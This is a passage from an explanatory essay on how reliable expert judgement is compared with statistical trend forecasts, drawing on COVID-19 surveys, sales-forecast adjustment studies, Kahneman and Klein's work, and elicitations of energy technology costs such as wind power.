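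Forecasting a real event is a harder test, because the expert must also judge what will happen. Recchia, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. Most of the experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone estimated four quantities for the end of the year, then gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

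| Quantity by 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Laypeople whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

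The experts did much better than the public, and better than the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test, so skill with numbers doesn't explain their whole advantage. On the last two questions, the experts may have already known the early estimates of the fatality rate.

The experts were still overconfident. A well-calibrated person would capture three of the four outcomes on average, but the experts averaged 1.8. Individual experts did worse than the group median in the table suggests. The group median for infections was too low by a factor of 1.6, while the typical expert was wrong by a factor of 3.2, because some guessed far too high and others far too low.

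The survey isn't a clean test of exponential growth bias. By April 2020 the country was in lockdown, and deaths over the rest of the year depended on policy and behaviour as well as on compounding. The experts, whom Recchia and colleagues recruited through social media, probably answered quickly without running a model. The order of the questions may also have made them look more overconfident than they were. Everyone gave a best estimate before a range, and people who have just named a number tend to keep their range close to it.

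Recchia and colleagues also describe a survey with a much shorter horizon, of less than two weeks. On 16 and 17 March 2020, 18 American specialists in modelling infectious disease estimated the smallest, most likely and largest number of cases that the United States would have reported by 29 March. The reported total was 139,061, which exceeded the largest estimate of 15 of the 18. These specialists work with exponential growth professionally, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain their errors. Reported cases also depended on how fast the country expanded testing, which a model of the disease alone would not predict.

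Overconfidence is common among professionals in other fields too. Lin and Bier analysed about 5,000 ranges from 27 studies, mostly of experienced people answering questions about their own work. Each range was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, but in every study fewer than 90% did. The shortfall varied a lot, and on some questions people were underconfident. Weather forecasters, who find out quickly and often whether they were right, are well calibrated.

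### From students to engineers

None of these experiments asked engineers to forecast a technology they were building. The closest evidence comes from the disease modellers, who knew their subject and the mathematics of growth.

The arithmetic error should transfer least. An engineer who plots performance on a logarithmic scale every month only has to extend a straight line, which people do fairly well. If the engineer states only a rate and the forecaster compounds it by computer, the compounding can't introduce the error. The error can still occur if the forecaster asks the engineer for a cost in 2035 and works backwards to a rate. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, working backwards this way would turn a growth rate of 26% a day into 9.5%.

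Damping is more likely to persist on a logarithmic plot, because the plot doesn't show whether the line will continue. Harvey and Reimers found damping on steep straight lines as well as on curves. Their participants saw made-up sales figures on ordinary scales, so the size of the effect on an engineer is unknown. It would probably pull forecasts towards whatever rate the engineer thinks of as normal, making them too low for unusually fast technologies and too high for unusually slow ones.

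The evidence is strongest for overconfidence, and engineers who make ten-year forecasts lack the rapid feedback that helps weather forecasters. Overconfidence also makes a judgement seem to deserve more weight than it does. If 75% ranges contain the outcome only 45% of the time, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the true errors are about twice as large as the ranges imply. Suppose an engineer's range implies a typical error of 0.05 log points a year but the true figure is 0.10, and the trend's typical error is 0.067. If the two errors are unrelated, a forecaster who takes the range at face value would give the engineer's judgement a weight of 64%, when the best weight is 31%.

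## Experienced forecasters who adjust statistical forecasts

Most participants in those experiments were students or members of the public, and they had no statistical forecast to correct. In many jobs, professionals receive a statistical forecast and can change it. An engineer who is asked whether a trend will continue does something similar. Researchers have compared such professionals' forecasts with those from formulas since the 1950s, but mostly for the coming weeks or months.

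### Clinical against statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies on predicting outcomes such as success at college or a return to crime. The studies compared a professional's judgement after studying the case (clinical prediction) with a formula that combined a few recorded facts in the same way every time (statistical prediction). *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though the professionals had more information.

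Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), gathered 136 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, from medicine and psychology. The formula did better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinician did better in 8. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. But a clinician who is less accurate than a formula may still know something that would improve it.

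Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency. In 1970 Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from 11 personality-test scores, then built a formula to imitate how each clinician used the scores. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores. An engineer who estimates progress at 20% a year on Monday and 25% on Friday, with no new information, is inconsistent in the same way as the clinicians.

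### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case where the person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, and anyone who knows about this one should ignore the 90%. Similarly, a battery engineer might know that the only plant making a key material burned down last week.

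People who adjust statistical forecasts see exceptions where there are none. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 forecasts involve a real exception. An expert spots 45 of them (90%), but also reports an exception in 190 of the 950 ordinary cases (20%). Only 45 of the 235 exceptions the expert reports, or 19%, are real.

False alarms are common because every case has unusual details, few of which affect the outcome. People also find patterns in random variation. Lim and O'Connor (1995) found that people kept adjusting statistical forecasts even when a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, people also tend to be too optimistic and to ignore information that doesn't fit their beliefs.

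Even a real exception may matter less over ten years than over one. If a technology has been improving by 30% a year and a fire stops progress for a year, improvement that year falls to zero. Over ten years, total improvement falls from 13.8-fold to 10.6-fold, which is still about 27% a year. An engineer who lowers the ten-year forecast to 15% a year because of the fire is treating a temporary setback as permanent.

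### Half model, half manager

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied whether managers could improve a model's forecasts in five business situations. In one, described in *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products*, buyers predicted demand for clothes in a catalogue. In all five, a combination of the model's and managers' forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

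They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, and tested the models on data not used to fit them. The combination raised R² by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two inputs, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. They also assessed a rule of thumb that weights the two forecasts equally.

Researchers isolated a manager's own contribution by splitting each forecast into the part that the model's variables could explain and the rest, which they called intuition. Suppose a buyer expects to sell 1,300 of a dress, but the buyer's past forecasts imply 1,100 for a dress with that price and place in the catalogue. The extra 200 is intuition. If dresses whose forecasts include such an extra amount tend to sell better than the model predicts, the buyer knows something that isn't in the model.

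The buyer's extra 200 will contain some error as well as knowledge. Averaging the buyer's forecast equally with the model's halves both. Halving an error cuts its square to a quarter, so the average can be more accurate even though it discards half of what the buyer knows. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* splits forecasts in a similar way to explain why averaging can work even when the experts are biased.

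This is some of the best evidence that an experienced person can add information to a formula. But the 16% is an average over five situations, and a particular manager may have added much less. The managers also made their forecasts independently of the model, unlike an engineer who starts from the historical trend and adjusts it. Most later research is about that kind of adjustment.

### Company sales forecasts

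Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software produced a sales forecast for each product, and staff then changed the forecasts they thought were wrong. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

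*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, describes the four companies in more detail. Three made drugs, food and household products and forecast a month ahead. The fourth was a retailer that forecast a week ahead. The manufacturers changed most of their forecasts (between 61% and 92%). At all four companies, staff from several departments agreed the final figure in a meeting. The results therefore describe group decisions, and an individual might do better or worse.

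| Change to the forecast | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction | Median error before | Median error after | Median error if sales repeat the last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 25.2% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
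| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 14.7% |

Large changes probably did better because people make them when they have strong evidence, such as a planned promotion, and make small ones when they have only a hunch. But when Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smaller half of all changes in data held back for testing, accuracy didn't reliably improve. Many of the small downward changes were in the right direction but should have been larger.

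When the manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell, but the mean error rose from 29% to 40% because a few of the changes made the forecast far worse. A company with thousands of products can absorb a few such mistakes more easily than a forecaster who relies on one engineer's answer to one question.

The retailer's staff improved the statistical forecasts they lowered, but they were correcting a poor model. They would have done better still by assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's. An engineer who improves a badly fitted trend may therefore add nothing to a well-fitted one.

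Optimism was the main problem with raised forecasts. About 66% of them at the manufacturers and 83% at the retailer were higher than actual sales. Timing doesn't seem to explain this. If staff had just expected rises one period too early, few of their next changes would have gone the wrong way, but at the manufacturers a third did. Some of the bias came from the companies' incentives. One manufacturer preferred to forecast too high, and the retailer's staff often confused expected sales with the stock they wanted.

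People can also read too much into good results. Cox and Summers, in *Heuristics and Biases in the Intuitive Projection of Retail Sales*, found that experienced retail buyers allowed too little for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A simple statistical model that allowed for it predicted sales better than the buyers did. An engineer who has just had an unusually good year in the laboratory could make the same mistake when forecasting the next ten.

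Fildes and colleagues also tested the equal average on the companies they studied. Because the staff had already seen the statistical forecast, averaging halved every change they had made. In the test data, halving the upward changes cut the median error from 21.7% to 18.1% at the manufacturers and from 41.8% to 31.1% at the retailer. Halving the downward changes raised the retailer's median error from 19.4% to 23.2% and the manufacturers' mean error from 30% to 49%.

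A formula that used each company's past adjustments to decide how much weight to give new ones did better overall. At the retailer, it cut the median error from 41.8% to 21.1% for raised forecasts and from 19.4% to 11.8% for lowered ones. The researchers could base the formula on thousands of past adjustments, far more than any engineer's record contains.

The sales evidence gives some support for trusting an engineer who expects slower progress than the trend over one who expects faster progress, at least where the engineer's employer gains from optimism. But trend damping makes people's forecasts of fast growth too low, so a low figure may reflect that bias. Another result from the companies is more useful here. Adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement in sales cut the median error by 6 points after a rise and 12 after a fall, while adjustments against it made little difference.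 Staff who expected a reversal therefore gained little by acting on it. An engineer who expects a fast trend to slow, but can't name a cause, is in a similar position.

### Whether more expertise helps

In a 1980 article, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong made the best-known case against paying for expertise. He argued that, beyond a low level, knowing more about a subject does little to help a person forecast changes in it. He called this the "seer-sucker theory", because people keep paying seers no matter how much evidence there is against them. If Armstrong is right, a forecaster gains little by consulting the world's leading battery engineer instead of a competent junior one.

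The British survey from April 2020 counts against a strong version of this claim, since experts forecast the course of the pandemic much better than numerate members of the public. However, the survey compared experts with people who had almost no relevant knowledge. Armstrong's claim allows that a little knowledge improves forecasts, and is about the effect of expertise beyond that. He also didn't think judgement was useless. In *Research on Forecasting*, a review of 25 years of work, Armstrong (1986) counted combining forecasts among the practices the research supported.

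Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 expert cancer researchers to forecast whether other laboratories could repeat the results of six mouse experiments. On average they gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five repeats with known results found one.

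The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In forecasts of statistical significance, experts averaged 0.61 for experiments close to their own work and 0.52 for the others. They were also more likely to give very high probabilities for experiments in their own area, and the more confident they were, the worse they tended to score.

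The difference between 0.61 and 0.52 is only marginally significant. The study suggests that specialists are more hopeful about their own area, which is a problem for a forecaster who wants to consult the engineer closest to a technology. It can't show whether specialists are worse at telling good experiments from bad ones, because all five repeats failed and anyone inclined to optimism would have scored badly.

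Other kinds of expertise did help. Experts with a higher h-index, a measure of how much a scientist has published and how often others cite that work, made more accurate forecasts. Experts were also better than trainees at forecasting whether a repeat would give a statistically significant result, but trainees were better at forecasting whether it would find an effect as large as the original. Long experience of how research turns out may help forecasters more than close knowledge of one experiment.

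There is also good evidence that specialists can make forecasts more accurate. McNees, in *Man vs. Model?* (1990), compared four prominent forecasters of the American economy, who adjusted their models by judgement, with three unadjusted models. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate overall. When McNees compared forecasts from the same models with and without adjustment, the adjustments helped more often than not, although the forecasters tended to adjust too much. These forecasters published frequently and saw the results within months or a few years, so they had many chances to learn from their errors.

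Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed evidence from several fields on when to trust experts' estimates of the risk of accidents. They list three ways an expert might forecast better than other people: private information, an understanding of causes, and a general skill at extrapolating. They conclude that expert judgement may deserve special standing only where it concerns local causes that the expert understands well. A judgement of whether a new coating will survive a thousand charging cycles meets that condition, but a judgement of the industry's average rate of improvement until 2036 doesn't, because that rate also depends on competitors, on governments and on technologies that don't exist yet.

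### The conditions for trustworthy intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions were often wrong. He compared evidence with Klein, who had spent much of his career studying firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right, and they agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen, and the person needs prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback.

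Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, though they couldn't at first explain how. Interviewers later identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein think large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast.

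James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992 by comparing professions. Livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and physicists were among those with real expertise, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts performed poorly. He too pointed to predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback. He added that experts do better when what they are judging stays the same, a condition that a constantly changing technology does not meet.

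Robin Hogarth showed that feedback can also teach the wrong lesson in environments he called "wicked". One example is an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing hands in between, which spread the disease, so each new case seemed to confirm the physician's skill.

An engineer's daily work meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions well. Materials behave in regular ways, and a test soon shows whether a design works. An engineer who tests one design a month for 40 years will see 480 results, but could make only four consecutive ten-year forecasts in that time and would learn the result of the last one at retirement.

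Technology is more regular than politics, so forecasts of decade-long rates partly meet the first condition. But much of that regularity is the steady compound rate, which the trend forecast already uses. To improve on that forecast, the engineer needs other reliable cues to the long-run rate, and has had almost no opportunity to learn which cues are reliable.

Some of the feedback may also be wicked in Hogarth's sense. If a firm believes an engineer who says a process has little room left to improve, it may stop paying for improvements, and progress will stall as forecast. If it believes an optimistic engineer, it may spend enough to make the forecast come true. In both cases the engineer appears to have predicted the technology's potential, even though the forecast partly caused the result.

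Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning that they are skilled at some tasks and weak at others. This encourages overconfidence, because success at familiar tasks makes people feel equally sure about unfamiliar ones. An engineer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether their ten-year forecast of the rate of progress deserves trust, even if they have been right about every design for years.

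Kahneman and Klein view engineers more favourably than most professions. They observe that engineers, like weather forecasters, typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence, and know when a different specialist would be a better person to ask. An engineer who hesitates to give a ten-year rate of progress may still be able to say which production step limits the cost today and whether its replacement has passed its tests, because daily feedback has trained those judgements.

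## Expert forecasts of technology costs compared with outcomes

Energy is one of the few fields where researchers have checked experts' long-range forecasts. Between 2007 and 2016 they ran many elicitations, which are planned procedures for expressing a person's knowledge as numbers with stated uncertainty, and some of the outcomes are now known.

### Six energy technologies

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert forecasts with statistical ones for six technologies. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, these were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that splits water to make hydrogen). They used four statistical models, based on either Moore's rule or Wright's law, and started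 each from various past years. They compared both sets of forecasts, which extended at most ten years ahead, with actual costs in 2019.

Each forecast came with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Both sets of forecasts were too pessimistic, as their medians were above the actual cost in five cases out of six.

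Those counts help to show whether experts improve a forecast that already uses the trend. Averaging the two doesn't help when the experts err in the same direction as the trend and by more. The models were closer in five cases and both approaches were too high in five, so in at least four cases the experts were too high by more than the models were. In those four, giving any weight to the experts' median would have made the forecast worse.

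Six technologies is a small sample, however. If the two approaches were equally good, a given one would still do better in at least five of six independent comparisons about 11% of the time. These comparisons weren't independent, since onshore and offshore wind share manufacturers and materials. Anadon, the senior author, warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the work covered one period and a set of correlated technologies. The researchers said nobody should take it as evidence that models do better in all or most cases.

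The comparison also slightly favoured the models, because the experts made their forecasts at the time, while the researchers produced the model forecasts afterwards, when they could know which kinds of model had worked well elsewhere. A model needs a data series, which a very new technology doesn't have. An expert may then be the only source of a forecast, although *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts have been poor at estimating the costs of such technologies directly.

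The finding that experts' ranges are too narrow has more support. Meng and colleagues also made 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. This fits the overconfidence that other researchers have found among professionals. But the comparison is between methods, so it does not measure any individual expert's accuracy.

### Wind power in 2015 and 2020

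In 2015 researchers surveyed 163 wind experts about the levelised cost of electricity, which is the price per unit that a wind farm must earn over its life to cover its costs. Each expert gave a median forecast for a typical project, a low figure with a 10% chance that the cost would be lower, and a high figure with a 10% chance that it would be higher. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compared these forecasts with actual costs over the next five years, showed what the experts got wrong, and reported a second survey from 2020.

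Onshore wind costs fell by 28% to 36% between 2014 and 2019, depending on the estimate, or 6% to 9% a year. Offshore costs fell by 28% to 49%. Both fell below even the low estimates of the vast majority of the 163 experts. The average forecast was therefore too high, but so were most individual forecasts, and anyone who had consulted one of the experts at random would very probably have received a range that was entirely too high.

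The survey result does not prove that the 163 experts were grossly overconfident, because they were all forecasting the same events. If something happens that any sensible person would have given a 5% chance, it falls outside everyone's range. The survey therefore provides only two outcomes for judging calibration, one onshore and one offshore, which are related.

For onshore wind, extrapolating the historical trend would have been no more accurate than the experts' forecasts. Costs had fallen by 10% to 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, and the experts' median forecasts were consistent with that rate. Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 35% to 46% per doubling.

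Offshore wind is the strongest evidence in the experts' favour. Some studies showed its costs rising significantly from 2000 to 2014, so a forecaster who extended the trend would probably have predicted further increases. The experts correctly forecast a fall, though they badly underestimated its speed. Adjusting the trend forecast towards their figure would have made it more accurate.

The experts also forecast turbine size, which engineers work on more directly than the cost of electricity. They named larger turbines as the most important source of lower costs. The yearly rates below follow from their forecasts for 2030 and the sizes manufacturers had reached by 2019.

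| Typical turbine | Capacity in 2014 | Forecast for 2030 | Growth a year implied by the forecast | Capacity in 2019 | Actual growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore, North America | 1.9 MW | 3.25 MW | 3.4% | 2.5 MW (US) | 5.6% |
| Onshore, Europe | 2.5 MW | 3.75 MW | 2.6% | 3.1 MW | 4.4% |
| Offshore, Europe | 3.4 MW | 11 MW | 7.6% | 7.0 MW | 15.5% |

The experts identified an important driver but underestimated its rate of growth by a factor of about two. Some of the growth may have come early and may be followed by a slower period, so five years of data aren't enough to tell whether the forecasts for 2030 were too low. But auctions and interest rates can't fully explain an error of this kind, because it concerns the machines themselves.

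The 2020 survey had 140 respondents. Their median forecasts of the cost of wind power in 2050 were 43% lower than those of the 2015 panel for onshore wind, 54% lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed and 45% lower for floating ones. Most of the difference arose because costs were already lower in 2020. Both panels expected roughly similar percentage falls from the costs at the time.

The second panel accepted that wind had become much cheaper but hardly changed its view of how fast costs would fall. It expected a decline of 17% to 35% by 2035, depending on the type of wind farm, or between 1% and 3% a year. For onshore wind, this implied a fall of about 13% per doubling of capacity, close to the long-run average and far below the rate of the previous five years. The panel was right to give those five years little weight if they were exceptional, but if they marked a lasting change,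 it repeated the first panel's error from a lower starting cost.

The respondents did raise their forecasts of how fast turbines would grow. In 2020 the median expert expected a typical new onshore turbine to have a capacity of 5.5 MW in 2035. That implies growth of 5.1% a year from the American median of 2.5 MW in 2019, well above the 3.4% implied by the earlier North American forecast. An engineer may thus quickly revise the rate expected for a technical measure while barely changing the rate expected for cost, and a forecaster who asks about only one of them could miss the inconsistency.

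Part of the difference between the surveys may come from their design. The 2015 survey supplied a default figure for the cost in 2014, and most respondents kept it. Respondents in 2020 had to give their own starting figure. Respondents to both surveys were also told to leave out changes in interest rates and materials prices. Anyone scoring the 2020 forecasts for 2025 would therefore first have to remove those effects from actual costs.

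### How much depends on which expert is asked

In the 2015 panel, the more accurate forecasts for offshore wind tended to come from a group of 22 "leading experts" whom the researchers had identified in advance. For onshore wind, the more accurate forecasts tended to come from people who knew whole wind farms or the market rather than single components, and from people who knew several regions. The type of organisation an expert worked for made no measurable difference. These results are a reason to trust a systems engineer over a specialist in blades or gearboxes, at least on the cost of electricity.

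However, the more accurate experts were also more optimistic. Costs fell faster than almost everyone had forecast, so anyone inclined to optimism would have scored well. As with the cancer researchers' forecasts, one surprise is not enough to tell whether the accurate experts knew more or were just more optimistic. By 2020 the leading experts, now a group of 55, expected only slightly larger falls than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant.

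Experts who gave wider ranges in 2015, measured from their median figure to their low one, also made more accurate forecasts. The width of a range is a more useful sign because a forecaster can see it before knowing the outcome, but this evidence still comes from the same unexpected outcome.

How sure experts sound also depends on who they are and how they are asked. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) pooled 16 elicitations of 169 experts on energy technologies. Academics gave wider ranges on average than experts from government or industry, and Americans gave wider ranges than Europeans. People interviewed in person gave wider ranges and lower best-case costs than people who answered by post or online.

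On these averages, a European engineer at a private firm who answers by email will tend to give a narrower range than an American academic in an interview, even if they are equally well informed. A forecaster would be wrong to treat that narrower range as a sign of better information. But the averages don't show whose ranges were right. Wider ranges would have helped in wind, where costs fell below most of the experts' low estimates, but they could be needlessly vague for a technology that changes slowly.

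In the elicitations, experts also estimated costs under different levels of research spending. When they assumed higher spending, their median and best-case costs fell by amounts that varied between technologies, but their confidence didn't change. An engineer's predicted rate of progress is therefore partly a forecast of budgets. Two engineers who agree about the technology itself can predict different rates if only one assumes that a government programme will continue.

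An expert's affiliation can affect the central estimate as well as the range. In three elicitations on nuclear power in the United States and Europe, industry experts expected costs in 2030 to be 32% higher than academics did. Spread over twenty years, that difference is about 1.4 percentage points a year, as large as the yearly decline that some wind experts forecast in 2020. The experts closest to construction were less optimistic here, so a forecaster can't assume that industry always leans towards optimism.

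Expert forecasts of battery prices show a similarly wide spread. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a study of electric lorries, describes a database of 1,100 forecasts in which the best-fitting price curve accounts for only about half of the variation. The forecasts as a whole put battery packs at around 100 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024.

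The study recommends extending the trend instead of relying on experts, with prices falling 28% per doubling of cumulative production and production growing 60% a year. It forecasts a price of 27 dollars in 2050. But falling from 100 dollars to 27 takes only four doublings, or about six years at 60% growth. The price would reach 27 dollars around 2030, so the 2050 date makes sense only if growth slows sharply. Extending the trend therefore still requires someone to judge when growth will slow.

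### Older forecasts and the people who scored them

Reviews of older forecasts cover far more technologies, but mostly assess whether something happened rather than how fast it improved. The best-known set is a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute think tank, published in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to score each forecast from 1 (remarkable and came true) through 3 (might still happen) to 5 (hard to see why anyone predicted it). A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

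One rater could decide whether a forecast passed. If four raters gave a forecast 1, three gave it 3 and one gave it 4, it would average 2.125 and fail, but it would pass if the last rater gave it 3 instead. Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the work for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that the eight raters differed greatly in how many of the forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

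Muehlhauser also looked at how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. If they meant that 90 or more of the innovations would arrive by 2000, they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but thinks the first is more likely, because they also gave chances as high as 83% to some innovations on a second, "less likely" list, which implies that they gave those on the first list even higher chances. Kahn and Wiener were futurists rather than practitioners, so their record is only indirect evidence about engineers.

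Results also vary widely by field. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, but not much more than half in any other field. George Wise made a similar tally in 1976 for 18 areas of technology. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the share of correct forecasts ran from 18% for housing to 78% in the best area, and many other old forecasts were too ambiguous to score. An expert on computers could therefore have a much better record than an equally skilled expert on housing. Steady compound progress in chips probably made the computing forecasts easier.

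Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, reached a much more favourable result. They scored forecasts from the 1990s of the military technology that would exist by 2020 and found an average accuracy of 0.76. Forecasts of information technologies were again more accurate than those of physical ones such as guns and missiles. In 89% of cases, the forecasters had named a direction that had either been realised or still looked promising.

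That last standard is very lenient. Albright's raters would have given a 3 to a technology that still looked promising, and a forecast that averaged 3 counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti also weren't disinterested judges, since they held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which plans research using such forecasts. In a later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they acknowledge that the standard matters, putting accuracy at 76% or better "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

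Forecasters look much worse when judged by commercial success. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" picked by *MIT Technology Review*. Only four had sales above 10 billion dollars. Eight technologies that the magazine had not picked had passed that mark, three of them with sales above 100 billion. Many of the magazine's picks may have worked well in a laboratory, which Kott and Perconti could have counted as a success.

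*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is the review most relevant to a compound rate. It tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, as were those that used quantitative rather than qualitative methods. But expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened. Experts were better than statistical methods at predicting whether something would happen, but worse at predicting when. Events that came at the wrong time were about as likely to be early as late.

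Forecasting a compound rate of progress means predicting when improvements will happen. An engineer who correctly expects a new battery chemistry to succeed may still be wrong by ten years about when it will reach a given price, and a reviewer who checks only whether it succeeded would count the forecast as correct. Some published hit rates therefore measure skill at predicting whether a technology will succeed, which a forecaster with a good trend doesn't much need. Those hit rates matter more for forecasts of whether a particular successor technology will arrive at all.

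Even the finding on methods needs care. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) recounts a 2012 retrospective by Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, in which only six of eight forecasting methods met the low standard of doing better than a random guess.

### Why costs fell faster than expected

The forecasts of energy technology costs were too high whether they came from people or from formulas. Psychological causes, such as protecting a reputation or habitually flattening trends, can't explain the error the two approaches shared, because they don't affect formulas. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces.

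Estimates from Wiser and colleagues suggest that the demand created by government support for wind power, acting through Wright's law, explains at most half of the fall in onshore costs between 2014 and 2019. Their estimates imply that cumulative capacity grew by about three-quarters of a doubling in that period. At the historical rate of a 10% to 20% cost reduction per doubling, that growth would have cut costs by 8% to 15%, but they actually fell by 28% to 36%. A forecaster in 2015 who applied the historical rate to the correct future capacity would therefore still have missed much of the decline.

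Each doubling of capacity also reduced costs more than before. Wiser and colleagues point to the rapid growth in turbine size and to auctions, which replaced fixed payments in many countries and forced developers to compete on price. Cheap borrowing and cheap steel helped too, but for onshore wind they narrow the gap between forecast and outcome by only about 5% of the cost. An engineer at a turbine manufacturer might have known about the larger turbines on order, but few engineers would have known how low developers would bid.

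Trend damping, a psychological bias, may explain why the experts did worse than the models. It should make experts too pessimistic about technologies whose costs fall quickly and too optimistic about those whose costs fall slowly. The forecasts for 2030 fit that pattern, since the models gave lower costs than the experts for modular technologies, which can be mass-produced, and higher costs for less modular ones. Gambhir (2021) also found that forecasters erred in both directions, overestimating the fall in nuclear power costs and underestimating the fall in offshore wind costs. Damping isn't needed to explain the experts' forecasts for onshore wind, though, because they matched the historical rate.

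Experts may also avoid stating extreme numbers they privately think plausible. Gambhir, who found that offshore wind costs had fallen faster than any of the 2014 forecasts in his comparison, told Quartz that experts fear ridicule if they forecast steep declines. An engineer who alone forecasts a 50% fall and is wrong will look foolish, while one who forecasts 20% like everyone else will share the blame if costs fall by 50%.

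The evidence for this reputational caution is thin. Respondents to the 2020 wind survey were promised that their individual answers would be confidential, and those answers still stayed close to the historical rate. In the elicitations that Nemet and colleagues pooled, people gave more optimistic best cases face to face than by post or online. If embarrassment were the main problem, one would expect the opposite, although a good interviewer may draw out possibilities that a form doesn't. Confidential answers could still be cautious, though, if years of cautious public statements have shaped what an engineer privately believes.

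The forecasts proved too pessimistic, although Wiser and colleagues had worried that people who work in wind power would be too hopeful about it. This result doesn't rule out wishful thinking among practitioners in general, because a surprise this large could easily have hidden a moderate amount of it.

Widening the range of an expert's forecast is easier to justify than raising every expert's rate of progress to correct for pessimism. Raising the rates would have worked well for solar or wind in 2010, but it would have made an error worse for nuclear power. It also assumes that the policies and market changes of one decade will have equally large effects in the next. A wider range is easiest to justify on the side of faster progress for modular technologies, where the experts' medians and low figures have both been too cautious.

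## Gordon Moore on chips and Mark Kryder on hard disks

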